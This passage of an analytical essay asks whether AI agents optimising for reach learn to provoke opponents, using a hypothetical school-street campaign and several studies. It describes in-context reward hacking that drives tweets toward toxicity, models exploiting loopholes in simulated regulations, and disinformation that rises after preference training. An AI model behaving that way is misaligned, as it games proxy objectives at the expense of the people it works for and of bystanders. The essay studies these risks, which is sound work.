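A campaign may also annoy people simply by using an AI agent. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them (*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 2026). Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk to them about it. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade. The table shows how much each of these two differences changed people's answers on a seven-point scale.

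| | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a human |
|---|---|---|
| The outreach is acceptable | US −0.50, UK −0.57 | US −0.58, UK −0.55 |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | US +0.87, UK +0.79 | US +0.19, UK +0.27 |
| I would avoid campaigns in future | US +0.42, UK +0.56 | US +0.38, UK +0.50 |
| I think worse of the organisation | US +0.38, UK +0.40 | US +0.55, UK +0.48 |
| I would take part | US −0.18, UK −0.23 | US +0.02, UK −0.03 |

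The changes in the last row could be due to chance, except the British drop for persuasion. People were therefore about as willing to talk to the AI as to a human, but they thought worse of the organisation that sent it. If real contact works the same way, an agent that tracks only how many people respond would miss the damage to the organisation it represents.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to react especially badly to an AI that openly tried to persuade them, but they did not find this in either country. In Britain, using an AI made less difference on several measures when the outreach was persuasive, perhaps because people already disliked persuasive outreach.

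The participants judged a short description of a chatbot but never spoke to one. The description plainly identified the chatbot as an AI, as new disclosure rules may soon require campaigns to do. The study didn't test provocation, but it found that Americans with colder feelings towards their opponents judged AI outreach more harshly. If provocation makes people dislike the other side more, it could make them less tolerant of the AI's next message, though a correlation can't establish that.

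### How parties responded to Facebook's ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts that prompted comments and sharing, hoping to encourage conversation between friends and family. According to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021, European political parties later complained to the company that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Some parties that had become more negative said they worried about the long-term effect on democracy.

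The parties' account is plausible, although they had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own choices, and one team's figure is an estimate rather than a measurement. A negative post also isn't always a provocation, since a party can criticise a budget without hoping for an angry reply. But a party could end up publishing mostly attacks without anyone deciding to provoke people, if staff saw which posts spread and wrote more like them.

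## Whether a reach objective leads an AI agent to provoke

People can drift into publishing attacks by copying whatever spreads, and so might an AI agent. The argument that an agent with the goal of maximum reach will end up provoking people has four premises:

1. The agent selects messages by their reach.
2. Provocation increases reach.
3. The agent's objective leaves out the costs of provocation.
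4. The agent can find the tactic.

If all four are true, the agent will provoke people even though nobody asked it to. But each is true only in some circumstances. The charity on Mill Lane controls some of these, such as the agent's instructions, while others depend on the platform or the model.

### How strongly the agent selects for reach

Telling a language model to reach as many people as possible doesn't make it maximise reach. If it writes a single post, it will probably produce something like Draft A, which sounds as if a charity wrote it. Most of the pressure to provoke comes from testing many versions and keeping the one that reaches the most people.

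Suppose 1 in 25 of the agent's drafts mocks drivers, and a mocking draft always spreads further than the others. If the charity sends the first draft it gets, the chance that the message mocks drivers is 4 percent. If the agent tests fifty drafts and sends the one that spreads furthest, the chance is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 percent.

| Drafts tested | Chance that the winner mocks drivers |
|---|---|
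| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 98% |

The model's tendency to mock people is no higher in the last row than in the first. So a charity that reads a few of its agent's drafts and finds them polite has learned little about what the agent will send.

The charity could choose a better goal than reach, but a lower level of the campaign can still use a proxy, as Meta's sample sales campaign did with link clicks.

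### Whether toxic posts get more attention

Provocation increases reach only in some settings. X has ranked posts higher for drawing replies, but startups without venture capital got less engagement when they were rude. A study of AI agents on their own social network found similarly mixed results.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a platform where every user is an AI agent. Most agents began with a short personality description. They remembered their past actions and chose for themselves when to post, reply, like or follow.

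The researchers used Google's Perspective API, software that scores text for toxicity, and found 9,813 agents with at least one toxic post. They measured engagement by adding up the likes, views and comments on each agent's posts. For 80 percent of these agents, non-toxic posts got slightly more engagement than toxic ones, but for the other 20 percent, toxic posts got far more. As a group, the 9,813 agents got slightly more engagement than agents that had never posted anything toxic (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations).

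An agent that learned only from its own results would therefore usually find that toxicity didn't increase reactions. Pooling results across agents could make toxicity look effective for all of them. Suppose a company runs five agents. Four of them average 100 reactions for a civil post and 95 for a toxic one, while the fifth averages 100 for a civil post and 300 for a toxic one. Across all five, toxic posts average 136 reactions. A company that looked only at that average would make every agent toxic, although four of them would get fewer reactions as a result.

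The Chirper agents were not trying to maximise reach, and the reactions of other AI agents are a poor guide to how people react. Toxicity is also an imperfect measure of provocation. Perspective would probably rate Draft C as harmless, because the joke about brave drivers contains no insult, and an agent can write an abusive post without wanting a reaction. But the study does suggest that a reach objective could lead an agent to provoke even if provocation fails most of the time, provided that the agent tests enough messages to find the cases where it works.

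### What reach leaves out

Suppose the charity could see everything that Drafts A and C would lead to before the council votes:

| | Draft A | Draft C |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| New supporters | 120 | 100 |
| Opponents mobilised | 20 | 200 |
| Supporters minus opponents | 100 | −100 |

An agent that maximises reach sends Draft C because it reaches four times as many people as Draft A. But Draft A would be better for the charity, with a score of 100 compared with −100 for Draft C. Draft C would have to win more than 300 supporters, rather than 100, to be the better choice.

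Counting new supporters instead of reach would give the right answer here, by 120 to 100, but it wouldn't always. If Draft C won 150 supporters, an agent that counted only supporters would send it, and the charity would end up with 50 more opponents than supporters.

The charity could also keep reach as the goal and subtract a penalty for each opponent. Draft C reaches 30,000 more people than Draft A and mobilises 180 more opponents, so the agent would prefer Draft A to Draft C only if the penalty exceeded 30,000 ÷ 180, or about 167 people reached for every opponent. If the charity guessed 100, the agent would still send Draft C.

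Even the right penalty only works on opponents the agent can count. The agent can easily count drivers who reply angrily online, but not those who write privately to a councillor. If it is penalised for angry replies, it might come to favour messages that make people complain elsewhere.

Experiments with other kinds of rules suggest this is a real risk. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems and trained language models to score points in them. They based 32 of the systems on real regulations but left out later amendments that had closed loopholes. In a social media example, a plan earned a point for every 1,000 views, lost 10 points if the platform removed the content and lost 100 if it suspended the account. Nobody told the models to look for loopholes, but the main model's plans exploited 61 percent of the loopholes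 that the omitted amendments had closed.

The researchers then multiplied the penalties by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. The heavier penalties discouraged the tactics that triggered them but didn't change the rewards for anything else.

Some harmful effects of provocation also reduce reach. X lowers the rank of posts that it expects readers to report, and a charity loses its audience if it loses its page. An agent that maximises reach over a year therefore has more reason to be careful than one that maximises it over a weekend, but neither has any reason to consider how the council votes.

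### Training on what an audience prefers

Many people cite *Moloch's Bargain* as evidence that competing for attention corrupts AI systems. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford wrote the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles in training and another 1,024 in testing. The audience consisted of 20 fictional people with different biographies, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each persona read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and picked the message it preferred.

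El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the message that most personas preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the personas' thoughts, so it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions. A model that had learned nothing useful would win 50 percent of these contests.

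| Contests won after training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The next table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each kind.

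| | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections, Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections, Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
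| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media, Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media, Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation on social media, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou checked 100 of the messages by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though less so about unsafe behaviour. They also repeated the experiment with personas described only by traits such as age and income, and most kinds of harm increased again.

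The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama produced less disinformation after the same training, while its posts became more popular. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama did at any stage. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing is smaller in absolute terms, at about three more deceptive sales pitches in every thousand.

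Harm and success are also less closely linked than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 12.5 percent increase in populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models and training methods. Llama gained the votes after text feedback, while Qwen's populist rhetoric increased after rejection fine-tuning, which gained it only 2.4 points. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but won almost no extra customers. Some of the harm may therefore be a side effect of the training that has little to do with what the audience wanted.

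Populist rhetoric comes closest to provocation. In one example, a model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training. After training, it wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which many progressives would object to.

Their objections could not have helped the message, however, because the personas could only choose between two messages. They could not reply in public, share a message or see how anyone else had reacted. Suppose the 20 personas were 12 parents and 8 drivers from Mill Lane. If the drivers hated Draft C, all eight would vote for its rival, whereas on a real feed they might show Draft C to their followers.

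The populist lines were therefore not provocation by the no-objection question, because they won by appealing to the personas who liked them. *Moloch's Bargain* is evidence that selecting for popularity can change what a model writes in ways nobody asked for, but it doesn't test whether a model learns to use opposition to spread its message.

Letting the personas reply might not be enough to test whether the agent would provoke people, either. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that simulated social media discussions often drift towards consensus, unlike those on the platforms they imitate. An agent that practised on such an audience might learn that provocation doesn't work, then discover that it does when it deals with real people.

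### Drift without any training

Even if a communications agent's model is never retrained, the agent still sees the results of its earlier messages. It can drift into harmful behaviour as it uses this feedback to improve its score, which is called in-context reward hacking. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 wrote increasingly toxic tweets as it tried to make them more engaging.

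Wan and colleagues ran the tweet task again on four models. The agent wrote a tweet on a given topic, then repeatedly revised its latest version to be more engaging. GPT-3.5 judged how engaging the tweets were, and Perspective scored their toxicity.

For each run, the researchers compared every pair of tweets and counted how often the later one was more toxic. Suppose four successive tweets have toxicity scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15. Toxicity rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one, which gives a trend of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The researchers counted toxicity as rising in any run with a trend above zero.

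The researchers also tested three remedies. In the first, they asked the model to check each tweet for harmful content and rewrite it if necessary. In the second, they told it to put safety before the task. In the third, their own method, LCO, the model lists safety rules for the topic and writes several tweets under those rules. It then combines the safer tweets and rewrites the more toxic ones, and GPT-4o picks from the results.

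| Runs in which toxicity rose | No remedy | Self-check | Safety first | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.54% | 58.76% | 42.10% | 46.15% |
| GPT-4 | 76.00% | 74.46% | 70.00% | 36.73% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.75% | 60.00% | 35.00% | 42.85% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.00% | 57.89% | 70.00% | 52.63% |

If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half the runs, so GPT-4's 76 percent is well above chance, and the 36.73 percent under LCO means that its tweets usually became less toxic. The measure also treats a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 the same as one from 0.1 to 0.9, so the table can't show whether any tweets became nasty.

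Wan and colleagues write that LCO beat all the other remedies on every model, but in their own figures the simple instruction to put safety first did better on GPT-3.5 and Qwen. The instruction did little for GPT-4, so a charity could not rely on it without first testing it on the model it uses.

Most of LCO's benefit for GPT-4 seems to come from listing the rules. Toxicity rose in 41.66 percent of runs with the rules alone, compared with 60.52 percent with the combining and rewriting but no rules. This supports the view that the drift happens partly because the objective leaves something out. A similar reminder helped on Chirper. Agents that first considered a toxic post's possible harm were 43 percent less willing to reshare it, though Hashemi and Macy measured only what the agents said they would do.

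GPT-4's tweets kept getting more engaging under LCO, at least as scored by GPT-3.5, so the extra toxicity wasn't necessary for a better score. The tweets may have become more toxic because strong language is an easy way to make a tweet livelier, and nothing in the task discouraged it.

Competition did not appear to make the drift worse when the researchers ran four copies of a model side by side and gave all of them the most engaging tweet from each round to improve on. Toxicity rose in 68.88 percent of GPT-4's runs, which is above chance but below the 76 percent for a single agent.

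As in *Moloch's Bargain*, no opponents took part. GPT-3.5 judged which tweet was more engaging, and nobody replied. The experiment shows that an agent can drift towards harsher language within a single task, which makes it more plausible that one could discover provocation by chance. These experiments do not show whether it would then keep provoking people because their replies spread its message.

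### What newer models might do

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The Chirper posts date from 2023 and 2024, Wan and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and El and Zou used models far smaller than the leading ones of their time. Nobody seems to have published the same tests on the strongest models of 2026.

Newer models are probably better at finding tactics that work. Liu and colleagues tested four models besides their main one, some of them released in 2026, and each found between 46 and 52 percent of the historical loopholes. Training wasn't essential. When the researchers sampled 60 plans from the main model without training it, the plans covered 54 percent of the loopholes, compared with 61 percent after training. A model that writes many drafts can evidently find a tactic it would rarely choose first.

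Newer models may also be better at refusing. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories in conversations with Americans who were unsure about them. The models increased people's belief considerably, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

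Such safeguards could prevent false bait, but not a joke like Draft C. The request behind the joke is also harmless, since the charity wants more people to hear about a school street. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when asked outright to hack a system, but almost never when asked for a plan that would score well, even if the plan exploited the same kind of loophole. When the models reviewed the loopholes they had found, they flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

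### Whether a persuasive agent needs to provoke

An agent might have little use for provocation if it could win people over by talking to them. AI systems have become very good at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

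British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed the policy at first, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

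The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A joke like Draft C doesn't use this advantage, and it annoys the drivers, some of whom a patient conversation might have won over.

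Open persuasion seems to work much better than covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

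Velez and colleagues point out, however, that a chatbot can't force anyone into that conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, calls getting people to engage a high bar. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects researchers measure have not appeared in the real world.

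A persuasive agent therefore still needs to attract attention, and its skill makes that attention more valuable. Suppose each draft links to a chatbot that explains the school street plan, and each conversation makes a person 21 percentage points more likely to support it. If 1 percent of readers open the link, Draft A leads to 100 conversations and 21 more supporters, while Draft C leads to 400 conversations and 84 more. Draft A still does better, with a net gain of 121 supporters against a net loss of 16 for Draft C, but the gap has narrowed from 200 to 137. If more than about 3.2 percent of readers opened the link, Draft C would do better.

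That calculation favors Draft C because it assumes that people who have read a joke at their own expense are as willing to talk as anyone else. If they were half as likely as Draft A's readers to open the link, Draft C would win only when more than about 9.5 percent of Draft A's readers opened it. Nobody seems to have measured how provocation affects people's willingness to listen afterwards, and that effect could determine whether provocation is useful to a persuasive agent.

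Replacing reach with persuasion as the agent's goal would create other problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports on research that found that the most persuasive chatbots give people many facts, but that the chatbots that give the most facts also make the most inaccurate claims. An agent rewarded only for changing minds might stop mocking drivers and start inventing accident figures. It could also be less effective if it were honest about its purpose, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in Britain, found that chatbots persuade people less when they disclose that they are trying to.

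The charity could get attention more simply by paying for it. At £6 per thousand people, advertising Draft A to another 30,000 would cost £180 and match Draft C's reach. If those people reacted like the first 10,000, they would add 360 supporters and 60 opponents. An agent without an advertising budget can't do this, so by saving the £180, the charity may give its agent a reason to send Draft C.

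## Who is harmed and who is wronged

Mocking drivers would save the charity the £180 it could have spent on adverts, but the row might harm other people. Researchers have measured some of the harm that hostile posts do. One person can also wrong another without harming them. A driver who enjoys arguing about Draft C, and never learns that the charity wanted his reply for publicity, may have lost nothing and still have a fair complaint. Conversely, drivers would be harmed but not wronged if the council closed Mill Lane after a fair vote and they lost a convenient road.

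### Whether hostile posts make people dislike each other

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile posts cause affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the other political side. The study took place during the last American presidential campaign, and the journal *Science* published the results in 2025.

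The researchers recruited 1,256 X users and reordered their feeds with a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with opponents. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The experiment lasted ten days, and nobody's feed changed for the first three. Over the other seven, some people saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than a comparison group, while others saw 23 percent more than a separate comparison group.

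Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The estimates are rough, since the confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. While using X, people who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry, by about five points out of 100, and people who saw more felt angrier by about the same amount. Neither difference in anger was detectable in the final survey.

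The results from the group that saw more hostile posts are more useful to a sender. The researchers added about 11 posts a day on average, or 76 over the week. If every post had the same effect, each one cooled a reader's feelings by about 0.03 degrees. Draft C would probably have a smaller effect, because a joke about a short walk has few of the eight features, if any, but some of the replies might have a larger one. The added posts also came from the reader's own side, so people grew colder by watching their allies attack opponents. A row over Draft C would expose both sides to such posts, since parents would see the joke and drivers would see other drivers' replies to it.

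Several other experiments found no change in how people felt about the other side. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not detectably change affective polarization. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed neither, perhaps because people kept following the activists they had found through the ranked feed.

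Experiments on Meta's platforms during the 2020 election found that several changes to what people saw had no detectable effect on polarization. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut what 23,377 people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave people chronological feeds for three months. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a test that removed political adverts for six weeks. Leaving the platforms altogether for six weeks also had no detectable effect, according to *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

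These findings can all be true because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi's participants viewed about 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile, so a 91 percent cut removed about 15 a day. Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources, whatever their tone, and their participants saw only 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day. If the effect scales with the number of posts removed, a reduction that small would warm people's feelings by about 0.17 degrees, probably too little to detect even in a study of that size. This comparison is loose because the two teams defined hostility differently. Politics also made up about a third of what Piccardi's participants saw, compared with about 7 percent for the typical Facebook user. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the comparison group's ordinary feed may have been milder than usual.

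Switching on X's ranking is also a blunt change. In the 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues, it raised the share of political posts that were hostile by only eight percentage points, a much smaller change than removing nearly all of them. Gauthier and colleagues add that feelings about parties are more rigid than opinions about a current event.

A longer experiment suggests that the effect is real but small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, but had no detectable effect on support for political violence. Examined separately, only two of the five clearly reduced polarization. One demoted toxic posts and promoted constructive ones, and the other added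 news, so removing hostility isn't the only way to reduce polarization.

Whom people follow may matter more than any single post. According to *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, paying X users to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers improved their feelings about the other party by 23.5 percent relative to a control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. A row that wins new followers for an aggressive account could therefore affect those followers long after the row is forgotten.

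None of these experiments could measure what happens when senders adapt. Milli and colleagues point out that the tests on Meta's platforms changed what some people saw, but not what everyone else had a reason to write. The European parties that blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking change for their attacks were describing a change in what senders had a reason to write. A communications agent is also a sender, because it writes the posts. One joke about drivers will not polarize a town, but thousands of agents that learned to spread messages by provoking opposition might have an effect that no experiment on readers would detect.

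### People caught up in the row

The harm to particular people is easier to see. The University of Liverpool's *Study reveals shocking abuse faced by local councillors in transport policy debates* (2025) describes a survey sent to 145 senior councillors and transport officers in Great Britain, a quarter of whom responded. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had received abuse on social media because of their role, and half said coordinated online campaigns had targeted them. Someone had published one councillor's home address and family details. Another feared that an aggressive motorist would attack them, and two said they planned to stand down.

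A quarter of 145 is only about 36 people, and officials who had suffered abuse may have been keener to answer. The published findings don't identify what set off the abuse, so it's unclear how much of it followed a provocation. But these officials are the sort of people a row over Mill Lane would reach. About ten of them said that pro-cycling advocates had been unhelpful or even hostile, and the lead researcher, Alex Nurse, thinks that overly forceful advocacy can undermine the schemes it supports. The officials rated email as the most effective way to influence them, followed by meetings and then social media, so the charity would be exposing them to abuse to do well in the least effective of the three channels.

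Abuse also reaches people who never took a public position. Oxfordshire County Council (2022) reported, in a joint statement with Oxford's city council, that staff as well as councillors had been abused over a plan for traffic filters in the city. The councils blamed inaccurate claims circulating online, so the case is closer to false bait than to Draft C, although there is no sign that anyone spread the claims in order to have them corrected. On Mill Lane, the target might be the officer who drew the map or a school receptionist who answers the telephone.

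The drivers who reply can also be harmed. Suppose one of them writes something foolish and the charity shares it with a weary comment. Its supporters may attack him online, each believing that they are standing up for children. He and the supporters are responsible for what they write, but the charity started the exchange because it wanted replies like his, so it can hardly treat what follows as bad luck.

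### What each side believes about the other

A row also misleads the people who watch it. In Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, participants guessed on average that 43 percent of Reddit users had posted a severely toxic comment, when the true figure was about 3 percent. Those accounts wrote about a third of everything on the site, which may have misled participants because people who see a lot of nasty comments assume that a lot of people wrote them.

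The size of the error depends on how "severely toxic" is defined. The 3 percent figure counts accounts with a comment that software predicted nine in ten people would find severely toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, the figure rises to 33 percent, and the public's guess is much closer. The error still seems to matter. When Lee and colleagues told people the true figure, those people felt better and saw less moral decline in the country, but they became no less cynical about others and no more trusting.

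People misjudge anger in a similar way. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that observers overestimate how outraged individual authors are. In experiments, this overestimate made a whole group seem angrier, more extreme and more hostile to its opponents.

In the earlier example, 74 of every 1,000 drivers who see Draft C reply to it, and the other 926 say nothing. A neighbour who reads the thread sees dozens of annoyed drivers and none of the silent ones, some of whom may not mind the closure. The silent drivers get an undeserved reputation for bad temper.

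The reputation can also get in the way of a settlement. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, found that people who share morally charged messages look more committed to their own side, but less open-minded and less worth talking to for people on the other side. After one furious reply, a driver who would have accepted a twenty-minute closure might look to the charity like someone not worth calling.

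### Why restraint is costly

A campaign might accept all this and still provoke people because it fears its rival will. Suppose drivers set up a real campaign with its own agent, and each side can either hold back or provoke. The numbers represent the value of each outcome to the two campaigns.

| | Drivers' campaign holds back | Drivers' campaign provokes |
|---|---|---|
| **Charity holds back** | 3 each | Charity 1, drivers 4 |
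| **Charity provokes** | Charity 4, drivers 1 | 2 each |

If the drivers' campaign holds back, the charity gets 4 points by provoking and 3 by holding back. If the drivers' campaign provokes, the charity gets 2 by provoking and 1 by holding back. Either way, provoking gets the charity one more point, and the same is true for the drivers' campaign. So both provoke and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions on one side don't solve it, because a charity that holds back alone gets 1.

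Campaigns that face each other repeatedly can do better. Suppose each side holds back until the other provokes, and from then on always provokes. A campaign that breaks the truce gains one point now and loses one point in every later round, so the truce is worth keeping if the campaign expects at least one more round on average. That requires at least a 50 percent chance, after each round, that another will follow. But a council vote fixes the last round in advance. Neither side has any reason to hold back in that round, so neither can reward the other for holding back in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the truce never holds. An outside penalty would work better. If a platform penalized provocation by more than one point, both campaigns would do best by holding back.

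The table's payoff of 4 for provoking alone is an assumption, and often a doubtful one. Rude tweets reduced engagement for startups without venture capital, and they might do the same for a small charity. If provoking alone were worth only 2, neither campaign would have a reason to start. But an agent that had learned from famous successes might expect a payoff of 4 and provoke opposition anyway.

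The table also covers only the two campaigns. Council officers, neighbours and most drivers don't choose either campaign's strategy, yet they suffer much of the harm. That is also why "they would have done it to us" is a poor excuse. It may answer a complaint from the rival campaign, but a driver who has never heard of that campaign has done nothing to deserve the charity's mockery.

### The argument that provocation wrongs opponents

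The case against provocation doesn't depend entirely on harm. It can be set out in five premises:

1. The sender chooses a message because opponents' anger will spread it.
2. Spreading the message advances something those opponents are against.
3. The opponents have not agreed to help.
4. The sender gets their help by going around their judgement about whether to give it.
5. It is wrong to use people in this way without a strong enough reason.

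If all five are true, provoking opponents wrongs them unless the sender has such a reason.

Premise 1 is the definition of provoked opposition, so the argument doesn't apply to Draft B. Premise 2 is usually true, since a driver who quotes Draft C to attack it is publicising a plan to close his own route. But if the drivers' campaign gains members from the row, its organisers may be delighted and would have little to complain about, though their neighbours might have more reason to complain.

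Choosing to reply doesn't mean that the drivers agreed to how the charity uses their words. This answers the natural objection to premise 3, which is that nobody forces them to reply. They are adults who know that other people read public posts, and they could scroll past, so they are responsible for what they write. But someone who signs a petition to save a library also writes down her address willingly, and she hasn't agreed to let the organiser sell it.

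To test whether the drivers would agree, suppose the charity added a line to Draft C saying that it hoped angry replies would show the campaign to more people. If 20 of the 74 drivers would still reply, the charity is using only the other 54 without their consent. The choice to scroll past is also less free than it sounds, because a driver must either leave the mockery unanswered or spread it by replying. Draft B puts him in a similar position, but it at least makes a claim he could refute.

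### Whether provocation is manipulation

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. If manipulating people means bypassing their reason, as a subliminal message might, then Draft C isn't manipulative. Drivers understand the joke and have a good reason to be annoyed by it.

On broader accounts of manipulation, the charity may be manipulating drivers. Robert Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulators think appropriate. By that standard, a charity that thinks mild mockery deserves mild irritation manipulates nobody by causing it, but it does manipulate drivers if it has the agent sharpen the joke until they are angrier than it thinks the subject warrants. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how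 people make decisions. Drivers can see Draft C, but the charity hides its purpose, which they would most want to know before replying.

Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) offers the account that best fits a campaign run by software. On Klenk's view, manipulators want a certain reaction and don't care whether their method gives people good reasons for it. They need not hide anything. A charity fits that description when it sends whichever of fifty drafts people share most, even if nobody there meant to deceive a driver. But the account is broad enough to include a catchy tune that sells soap without giving anyone a reason to buy it, and few people think the soap company has done something terrible. Calling Draft C manipulative therefore doesn't settle how bad it is.

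All persuasion uses emotion, as campaigners may point out, and emotion can be a sensible response to facts. A photograph of a child jumping out of a car's way on Mill Lane may frighten parents, but their fear is about the danger that the charity wants them to consider. Drivers are angry at Draft C because it mocks them, and the charity wants that anger to reach somebody else, not to change what the drivers think of the plan. The campaigners' point is a good defence of emotional appeals to the people who feel the emotion, and of plenty of satire, but not of Draft C.

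Premise 4 is therefore true of only some drivers. The charity bypasses the judgement of drivers who would have kept quiet if they had understood the plan, but not that of drivers who understand it and still think a reply is worthwhile.

The charity's supporters may also have a complaint. In *Moral Outrage Porn* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen and Bekka Williams compare some uses of outrage to "food porn", pictures of meals that people enjoy without cooking, paying or getting fat. Moral outrage porn is material expressing outrage that people use mainly for gratification, without the usual difficulties of dealing with a moral problem. Nguyen and Williams worry that people who use it will come to prefer simple moral views because these make the outrage more enjoyable.

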